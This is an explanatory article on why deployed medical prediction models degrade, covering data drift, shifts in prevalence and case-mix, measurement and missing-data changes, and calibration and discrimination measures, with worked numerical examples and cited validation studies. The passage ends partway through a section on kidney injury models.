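# Data drift, class imbalance and correlated features as causes of failure in deployed medical prediction models

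## What is a medical prediction model, and how is its failure measured?

A medical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into a probability of a stated outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, such as a malignant ovarian tumour. Prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Many models are regression equations, which add up the patient's characteristics with fixed weights. Newer ones use machine-learning methods such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but note that very few models are in routine use.

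A medical prediction model can perform well in testing and badly after deployment. Three causes account for much of this. Data drift means patients, measurements or treatments change after training, so the relations in the training data no longer hold. Class imbalance means the outcome is rare, so even when a model ranks patients well by risk, most of its alarms can be false. Correlated predictors vary together or with hospital routine, so one cannot tell from the training data which of them matters, and predictions go wrong when the correlation changes.

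### From the patient record to an alert

A hospital might score every adult on its general wards for the risk of deterioration within the next 24 hours, meaning death on the ward or transfer to intensive care. One real system of this kind is eCARTv5, which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

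The model's inputs come from the electronic health record, where nurses enter measurements such as respiratory rate and the laboratory files its results. Software assembles the latest values into a fixed set of predictors. eCARTv5 has 97, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, time of day, nursing assessments and trends. When a value is missing, the software carries the last known one forward, but blood gas and lactate values expire after 24 hours because clinicians tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. These rules are as much a part of the model as its equation, and they make its output depend on the habits of the people who fill in the record.

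The model computes a probability from the predictors and recomputes it whenever a new observation arrives, which happened a median of 46 times per admission in the older records that Churpek and colleagues used for testing. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Some systems have two thresholds, such as those for the amber and red alerts in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. The displayed score is not always a probability. For example, eCARTv5 rescales its output to 0–100, and only 9.0% of scores of 93 or more were followed by deterioration within a day.

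Choosing the risk threshold for an alert means weighing missed deteriorations against false alarms. A hospital that alerts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one, which implies that the benefit of catching a deterioration is nine times the harm of a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should rest on medical grounds, and that picking the threshold with the best statistics is inconsistent with decision theory.

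### The measures, on one set of numbers

In this invented example, the hospital scores 10,000 patients once each, and 100 of them deteriorate within a day. The model gives only four different risks, to keep the arithmetic short. The last column, used later, doubles every prediction.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Deteriorated | Doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 | 0.4% |
| 1,400 | 1% | 14 | 2% |
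| 400 | 7.5% | 30 | 15% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 40% |

*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c statistic. Pair every patient who deteriorated with every patient who did not, and take the share of pairs in which the first had the higher predicted risk:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} I(p_i>p_j)$$

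Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of patients with and without the event. $I$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as half. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs, and the model ranks 864,800 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.87. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In the table it is perfect: of the 400 patients with a predicted risk of 7.5%, exactly 30 deteriorated. Real data are never so tidy, and analysts summarise the disagreement with two numbers. Write $L=\ln(p/(1-p))$ for the log-odds of the predicted risk. The calibration intercept is the value of $\alpha$ that best fits the outcomes in

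$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event})=\alpha+L$$

Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average. The calibration slope is the value of $\beta$ in the looser equation

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event})=\alpha+\beta L$$

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

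The *Brier score* reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted risk and $y$ is 1 for a patient with the event and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, but when the outcome is rare, a low score means little unless it is compared with the score from giving every patient the same risk. The example scores 0.0090, while giving every patient a 1% risk scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

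The remaining measures need a threshold. At 10%, the hospital alerts on 200 patients, of whom 40 deteriorate (true positives, TP) and 160 do not (false positives, FP). *Sensitivity* is the share of events that an alert preceded, 40 of 100. *Specificity* is the share of event-free patients without an alert, 9,740 of 9,900, or 98.4%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that the event follows, 40 of 200, or 20%. *Net benefit* puts the hospital's own trade-off into the sum by charging for false alarms at the odds of the threshold $t$:

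$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{40}{10{,}000}-\frac{160}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{1}{9}=0.0022$$

That equals the benefit of 22 true alerts and no false ones per 10,000 patients. The net benefit is 0 for never alerting and −0.10 for alerting on everyone, so the model does better than both strategies at this threshold.

Now double every predicted risk and leave the patients as they were.

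| Measure | Original | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Events predicted (100 occurred) | 100 | 200 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.83 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.94 |
| Brier score | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| Alerts at the 10% threshold | 200 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 70% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 11.7% |
| Net benefit | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |

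The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling them all doesn't change it. Measures that depend on their size get worse, except sensitivity, which improves because the hospital now alerts three times as often. The extra alerts all come from the 400 patients whose true risk is 7.5%. They add 370 false alarms and 30 true ones, or about twelve false alarms for each true one, when the hospital had been willing to accept nine. Net benefit halves, and the Brier score is slightly worse than that of the constant 1% guess. The same failure can occur without any change to the software if better care halves every patient's true risk, because predictions that were accurate last year are then twice as high as they should be.

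Van Calster and colleagues give a starker example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would steer even the women at highest risk away from advanced surgery, but the AUROC would stay at 0.91. ADNEX's actual predictions were too low in the 894 women on whom they tested it, with 23% more cancers than predicted. Correcting the predictions left the AUROC at 0.911 and improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. But accuracy, the share of women classified correctly at the 10% risk threshold, fell from 79% to 69%. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal errors, whereas a 10% threshold is used because a missed cancer is worse.

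### What counts as failure

A deterioration model can fail by ranking patients' risk poorly. Widely used scores have AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.78 in adult inpatients and often detect fewer than a quarter of events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

A model can also rank patients well but give the wrong absolute risks. How much this matters depends on whether the errors fall near the risk threshold at which doctors would change treatment. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model for death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The observed number of deaths was within about 1% of the predicted number, but the calibration slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above 20%. They judge that the model might still be useful, since its calibration was very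 good around the plausible thresholds of 5% to 10%, and doctors are unlikely to treat a patient differently for being at very high risk instead of high risk.

Too many alerts is a failure in its own right, because staff learn to ignore them. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses. With thresholds set for similar sensitivity, eCARTv5 would have triggered alerts for 20% of admissions and the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into a widely used record system, for 34%. The extra 47,710 patients with alerts bought nothing: the Epic score caught 304 fewer deteriorations. (The team's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent repeat would be welcome.)

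Finally, a model can harm one group of patients without the harm showing in its overall performance figures. Collins and a co-author found that the Framingham score, a long-established calculator of heart risk, overestimated risk in men of all ages. Collins and colleagues therefore want performance reported by sex, ethnic group and hospital as well as overall. Churpek and colleagues found that the AUROC of eCARTv5 ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across the subgroups they examined, which is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients but does not measure its calibration within each group.

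### Training, validation and deployment

In *training*, or development, an algorithm fits the model to past patients whose outcomes are known. Testing the model on those same patients overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues showed this by fitting models to data from a trauma trial, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. With small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the large-sample value was 0.815.

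*Internal validation* corrects for this overestimate of performance within the same population. Developers may hold back a random part of the data for testing, or use bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, they redraw the dataset many times with replacement and rebuild the model each time. They measure how much worse each rebuilt model does on the original data than on its redrawn data, then subtract the average drop from the original model's measured performance. *External validation* applies the finished model, unchanged, to new patients. It is *temporal* if the patients come from the same place at a different time and *geographic* if they come from somewhere else. *Deployment* is live use, when scores reach clinicians and can change what they do.

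Only external validation tests how a model copes with drift or differences between hospitals, and it is less common than internal validation. Among more than a thousand studies in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), 40% used resampling methods such as the bootstrap, 32% used separate data, and just two aimed only to test an existing model. In intensive care, one third of the studies in the review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* included an external validation, in which the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

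### Why one good validation does not settle the matter

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model should ever be called "validated", because patient populations and measurements vary, and both change over time. Yet a hospital considering a model will often treat it as validated after finding one favourable external study.

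How well a model ranks patients by risk depends partly on the population. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients better at the specialist centres. A change in the mix of patients can lower the AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct, because similar patients have similar risks and are harder to rank. Across 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data, and about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike.

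Differences in measurement are harder to see. When 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals recorded whether women with ovarian tumours took hormonal therapy, a fifth of the variation in the answers was due to which clinician asked. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement does not always help, because a model trained on imprecise values can perform worse when given precise ones. The paper's two long-run examples, a heart-surgery score and a set of kidney-injury models, both overestimated risk more and more over time.

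Researchers tested a model for death from covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new hospital ran from 23 to 189. The model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur there, or about half as many, and a study at a single site could have found any ratio in that range.

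Other models perform more consistently across settings. Collins and colleagues cite a covid-19 deterioration model whose AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in every British region where its developers tested it. They reason that each further good result makes success in an untried setting more likely, without guaranteeing it. However, these results only show how well the model ranks patients within one national health service, and calibration is usually more fragile than ranking. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital validate a model locally before using it, then monitor it. They quote a rule of thumb that such a validation needs at least 100 to 200 events, which means at least 10,000 to 20,000 patients if one in a hundred deteriorates.

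## How does hospital data change, and what does each change do?

When hospital data change, the effect on a model's ranking and calibration depends on which part of the data has changed. Write $x$ for a patient's predictors and $y$ for the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of predictors and outcome. It factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

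In the first factoring, $P(x)$ is the mix of patients and $P(y\mid x)$ is the risk for given predictors, which the model estimates. In the second, $P(y)$ is the prevalence and $P(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of predictors among patients with the event and among those without it.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines "dataset shift" as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The table gives the main kinds. A "correct" model here is one whose predictions equalled the true risks in the training population.

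| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Ranking | Calibration of a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Can get better or worse | Holds |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Holds | Fails, but one formula restores it |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Nothing in general | Can fail | Fails |

Researchers don't use the names in the table consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one that requires $P(y\mid x)$ to change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. It uses "covariate drift" for any change in $P(x)$, whether or not the risks change. The kinds of shift also overlap mathematically. A change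 in prevalence alters the risk for given predictors, so label shift is a special case of concept shift. It has its own name because a hospital can correct for it with a single number.

### Covariate shift: a different mix of patients

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, when the predictors relate to the diagnosis in the same way in both groups. A model that gives the right risk for every combination of predictors stays well calibrated on the younger patients. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves this in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. The calibration error at each $x$ is $|f(x)-P(y=1\mid x)|$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. If that error is zero at every $x$, its average is zero for any mix of patients.

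Ranking, however, can get worse when the mix of patients changes. The invented hospital in the previous section had 10,000 patients in four risk groups, and the AUROC was 0.87. Suppose the 8,000 patients in the lowest-risk group now go to another site. Of the remaining 2,000, 84 deteriorate, and the predicted risk in each group is still exactly right. But the AUROC falls to 0.81, because the easiest comparisons were those involving the lowest-risk patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might retrain the model unnecessarily.

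The proof assumes conditions that real models often fail to meet. The new patients must resemble some of the training patients. A model fitted only to adults, for example, has no tested predictions for infants. The model must also have been right throughout the range of risks, not just on average. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested, which overestimated risks above 20%, would do more harm in a sicker population. Finally, $P(y\mid x)$ must stay the same when $x$ includes only the predictors that the model uses. Rotalinti and colleagues mention early covid-19 models that did not include vaccination. Once vaccines arrived, two patients with identical predictors could have quite different risks, and the change in vaccination, which the models did not record, looked like concept shift.

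### Label shift: a different prevalence

In label shift, the event becomes more or less common, but patients with the event look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the event and specificity only on patients without it, so sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and therefore the AUROC, stay the same.

Calibration fails, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence in training. The odds of the event for a patient with predictors $x$ are

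$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Under label shift the first fraction on the right does not change. If the prevalence moves to $\pi'$, only the last factor is different, and dividing the new equation by the old one gives

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the prevalence odds go from 1/9 to 1/19, a ratio of 9/19 or 0.474. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. Multiplying those odds by 0.474 gives 0.203, which is a risk of 0.203/1.203, or about 17%.

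| Stated risk | Correct risk after prevalence falls from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

The correction roughly halves low risks but barely changes high ones. When the two classes are well separated, most predictions are close to 0 or 1, which is why *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the correction may matter little in that case. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every prediction, here ln(9/19) = −0.75. An uncorrected model would therefore have a calibration intercept of −0.75 and a slope of exactly 1.

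*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated where it was trained, needs the correction. The formula requires the original outputs to be real probabilities, a condition that Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, where they write the same rule as a multiplication of odds. The training data can also have the wrong prevalence from the start. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many patients with and without the disease to include. Developers also change the prevalence deliberately when they rebalance their training data.

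### Diagnosis and prognosis

Van Amsterdam argues that the shift to expect depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms used to predict it. The disease should still produce the same symptoms at a clinic that sees more cases, so a diagnostic model should face label shift and still rank patients equally well. In prognosis, the patient's present characteristics cause the later outcome. A different clinic sees a different mix of characteristics, so a prognostic model should face covariate shift and stay calibrated. When a third factor causes both predictor and outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, a change in that factor can disturb both ranking and calibration.

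Van Amsterdam tested half of this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. Relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration. Many diagnostic models also use predictors that are not symptoms, such as age. He also acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in reviews of diagnostic models, probably because disease is often more advanced where it is more common, which changes $P(x\mid y)$ as well.

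The framework is most useful for diagnosing why a model failed. A prognostic model may lose some AUROC in a new hospital simply because the patients there are more alike. If it loses calibration, either something besides the mix of patient characteristics it uses has changed, or the model was never right for these patients. The heart-surgery score and kidney-injury models that Van Calster and colleagues describe are prognostic, and both increasingly overestimated risk, so covariate shift alone is a poor explanation for their errors.

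### Concept shift: a different risk for the same patient

If better care halves everyone's risk, as in the previous section, the model becomes poorly calibrated but still ranks patients almost as well as before. If a new treatment helps only some patients, their true risks fall relative to other patients' while their predicted risks stay the same, so the model's ranking also gets worse. The new risks could be anything, so there is no general correction like the one for label shift, and one has to observe outcomes again.

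*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely sold sepsis alert from Epic Systems because of spurious alerts. Covid-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many more patients had a fever for another reason. The paper also attributes the spurious alerts to a change in patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift. A pandemic can cause both kinds of shift at once by changing who comes to hospital as well as what their symptoms mean.

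Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift more narrowly, as a change in the risks with the mix of patients held fixed, and call it the hardest of the three kinds to deal with. They leave aside shifts that change both the risks and the patient mix, which they describe as rarer and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". In hospitals, such combinations do not look rare, and some are easy to solve.

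### When the measurements change

If a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal value of 1 becomes 88. The patients and their true risks stay the same, but the distribution of recorded values, $P(x)$, changes, and so does the risk at a given recorded value, $P(y\mid x)$. Dividing the new values by 88.4 reverses both changes.

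Measurement changes fit the three-way scheme badly. Rotalinti and colleagues classify them as covariate drift, but a correct model would remain correct under covariate shift in the strict sense. That did not happen in their example. A software update to mammography equipment altered the images slightly, and an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women for further tests.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, worked out what different measurement changes do. They relate a measurement $W$ to a more exact one $X$ by

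$$W=\psi+\theta X+\varepsilon$$

where $\psi$ is a constant offset, $\theta$ stretches or compresses the scale, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They then simulated models developed with one kind of measurement and tested with another.

- A constant offset, such as a glucose monitor that reads slightly high, shifts the calibration intercept but leaves the AUROC alone.
- Noisier measurements make predictions too extreme, because the model treats random error as real differences between patients. With one predictor, the average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66, and the median calibration slope was 0.38.
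- More precise measurements improve ranking but still spoil calibration. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and the slope was about 3.1, so predictions were bunched far too closely around the average.

A more precise test causes this damage because the small weight the model gave the old, noisy test is too low for the new one. The simulated errors were large, though, with noise of up to twice the predictor's standard deviation.

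Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested more realistic changes on three sets of real patients in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*. In nine scenarios, they changed how one predictor was measured, in both directions, and kept the patients the same. The calibration intercept ranged from −0.70 to 1.43 and the slope from 0.50 to 1.67, while the AUROC changed by at most 0.08. All these extremes are very uncertain because they come from swapping blood and urine tests for a pregnancy hormone in a dataset of 75 women.

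The results from the two larger datasets are firmer. One model for ovarian cancer counted any solid tumour part above 50 mm as 50 mm. Leaving out that cap gave a calibration intercept of −0.44 and a slope of 0.71. In a model for an inherited cancer syndrome, dropping more distant relatives from the family history and counting only parents, siblings and children gave an intercept of 0.41, which means that the true odds were about 50% higher than predicted. The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in both datasets. Models refitted with the cruder measurement usually performed almost as well, so the poor calibration came from developing a model with one measurement and using it with another.

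### When the pattern of missing values changes

Doctors order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so the existence of a result carries information. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) uses the term "selective measurement" for cases where the decision to record a predictor depends on the patient's characteristics or disease. The paper traces the resulting failures to the predictors that a reduced model omits. Without them, the relation between the remaining predictors and the outcome can differ between populations.

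In an invented example, doctors order a lactate test for the 10% of patients who worry them, and 8% of those patients deteriorate, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A model learns to assign an 8% risk to patients who have a lactate result. The hospital then adds lactate to the routine admission tests, so everyone has a result, and the average risk among patients with one falls to 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.25%. The model still predicts 8%, more than six times the new average, although the patients' health hasn't changed. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues warn that a standard set of orders can artificially inflate risk scores in this way.

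### What changes in a hospital, and how fast

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of data drift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. In one example of a technological change, a model that predicted death in intensive care suddenly performed worse after the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing how the data entered the model fixed the problem. When US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20% in claims from over 18 million adults. New tests can also change what a result means. Older troponin tests were positive almost only during a heart attack, but the high-sensitivity versions are positive in many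 other conditions.

Changes in population and setting include mergers, new treatments and new diseases. An urban hospital that buys rural practices also takes on their patients. A model that predicts the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. In England, predictions of cardiovascular risk drifted away from observed rates over the years, most plausibly because more people took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

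Payment rules provide the best example of changed behaviour. After US authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and sepsis recorded on admission rose 3.8-fold. Reported mortality among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun to code milder cases as sepsis. If so, patients with the label were no longer similar to those labelled before, and the label-shift formula would give the wrong answer even though the change resembles label shift. Patients change their behaviour too. After a celebrity's diagnosis, for example, people with few or no symptoms may come forward for testing. Doctors who use a model also change their behaviour, for instance by measuring its predictors more carefully in patients they already suspect are ill.

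The speed of a change affects how easily people notice it. Software updates and new codes take effect on a known date and can cause a sharp drop in performance. Better treatment and an ageing population have gradual effects, and Guan and colleagues point out that a slow decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, observe that if prevalence rises steadily over five years of data collection, the resulting model is calibrated to the middle of that period. The model is therefore about two and a half years out of date before anyone uses it. Revisions can take much longer. EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model, quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved, but its successor came 13 years after the original.

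Seasonal changes recur each year. A model fitted to a whole year of data may underestimate the risk of influenza in winter and overestimate it in summer, even when its annual average is right. A model can also rely too much on the season. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity in the United States, relied heavily on seasonal patterns and missed the H1N1 pandemic, which occurred outside the usual flu season.

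### Why the inputs alone cannot identify the shift

Predictors are available immediately, but outcomes can take days or weeks. The predictors alone are not always enough to identify what kind of shift has occurred, because different shifts can produce the same predictor data.

Take an invented sepsis model with fever as its only predictor. In training, 10% of patients had sepsis. Fever occurred in 60% of those with sepsis and 20% of those without, so 24% of all patients had a fever. This year 28% do. Here are three possible reasons:

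| | Patients with fever | Sepsis overall | Risk with fever | Risk without fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24% | 10% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Covariate shift: more patients of the feverish kind, at the same risks | 28% | 10.8% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Label shift: more sepsis, with the same symptoms | 28% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Concept shift: a virus causes fever in patients without sepsis | 28% | 10% | 21% | 5.6% |

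The hospital sees the same 28% in each case, but the right risk for a patient with a fever could be 25%, 43% or 21%. A thermometer that reads slightly high could also produce the 28%. Luijken and colleagues make the same point about validation studies, where the spread of predictions may differ because the patients differ or only because the measurement does.

Having more predictors helps somewhat in identifying the kind of shift. Under label shift, the new data must be a blend of the old patterns for patients with and without the outcome, so a combination of symptoms that no blend could produce rules it out. But a good fit doesn't prove label shift, because covariate shift can produce any mix of familiar patients. Concept shift can even leave the predictors unchanged, as when a new drug lowers the risk without affecting anything the model uses. Once outcomes arrive, a fall in performance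 alone doesn't show which kind of shift occurred, because all three can cause one, as Rotalinti and colleagues note. To tell them apart, a hospital has to compare the risks for given predictors, and the predictors for given outcomes, with those in the training data. Knowing about changes at the hospital, such as new laboratory equipment, also helps.

Methods that don't use outcomes therefore need an assumption about what changed. Saerens and colleagues assume label shift and estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions. Their method starts with a guessed prevalence, corrects every risk with the formula, and uses the average corrected risk as the next guess, repeating until the estimate settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that this kind of estimate, after a suitable calibration step, outperformed two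 newer methods on a range of datasets. Calibration matters because classifiers often give overconfident probabilities, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. In the fever example, the procedure would settle on a prevalence of 20%. If the virus were the real cause, the hospital would raise the stated risk for a patient with a fever from 25% to 43% when the true risk had fallen to 21%.

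## How much do models degrade in use, and what comes first?

Measuring how badly models fail requires records of their use, because the arithmetic of dataset shift shows only what can go wrong. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. During that time nobody retrained them or changed their predictors, alert thresholds or intended use, so any change in performance came from the patients, the staff or the data.

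System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis 6 to 12 hours ahead. Both use data from the electronic health record and prompt staff to act on high scores. System C helps specialists in outpatient clinics diagnose patients, mainly from laboratory results. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. The systems made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions each. Each cell below gives the figure at validation, in the first six months of use, and in the period after that.

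| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D: imaging | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

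All four systems got worse. In the later period, two System A patients whose predicted odds differed tenfold had true odds that differed only about fivefold, because $10^{0.71}\approx 5$. The intercept of −0.36 means the true odds were about 30% lower than predicted on average. Yet System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which could easily be chance. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen no problem with System A or B for half a year. System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest falls of the four, but its slope changed the least.

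Some of the early loss may not be drift. Averaged over the four systems, the calibration slope was 0.08 below its validation value in the first three months and 0.14 below it in the first nine. If the slope had started at its validation value and fallen steadily, the nine-month drop would be three times the three-month drop, but it was less than twice as large. Part of the drop therefore probably happened at launch, perhaps because a live system has to score patients before all their results are in. But performance also kept falling after launch.

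### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also tested which indicators of change were associated with a falling calibration slope. The regression coefficients below are standardised so that the indicators can be compared, and a more negative coefficient means a stronger association with a lower slope.

| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
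| Delay in data reaching the model | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which predictors are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The confidence intervals for demographics include zero in every system. When Kopanitsa pooled the data and left out one system at a time, the data-flow indicators explained 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, and the population indicators explained 5% to 7%.

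There are good reasons to expect this. The demographics of a hospital's patients seldom change much in two years, and a correct model stays calibrated when only the mix of patients changes. Missing and late data, by contrast, change the information the model receives about every patient. In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. Those are the inputs most likely to show that a patient has just become worse. If the software carries the last value forward, as eCARTv5 does, a patient whose blood pressure has dropped since the last reading still looks stable, and one who has recovered still looks ill. An old value is a noisy measure of a patient's present condition, and in simulations by Luijken and colleagues, noisier measurements also lowered the slope.

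The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from four systems in one organisation, and monthly figures over 18 to 24 months give each system at most 24 data points. Missing data and miscalibration both increased over the same months, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Kopanitsa's pooled model adjusts for time, and the data problems tended to come before the loss of performance, which makes a causal link more plausible. But both could still have a common cause, such as busier wards, which could delay paperwork and change who goes to intensive care. The regressions in the table also concern the calibration slope, so they can't explain why System D lost so much of its ability to rank patients.

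Kopanitsa excluded systems whose owners retrained them or adjusted their thresholds, so the results show only what happens to models that nobody maintains. Staff also acted on the predictions. If they prevent deterioration in patients with high scores, an accurate model will appear to overestimate those patients' risk. This could have contributed to the poor calibration of Systems A and B, but System A's outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the effect of prevention was probably small.

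### Longer records from kidney injury and heart surgery

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each on patients from the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same years. A model that still put the risk at 7.7% would predict 124 cases for every 100 that occurred.

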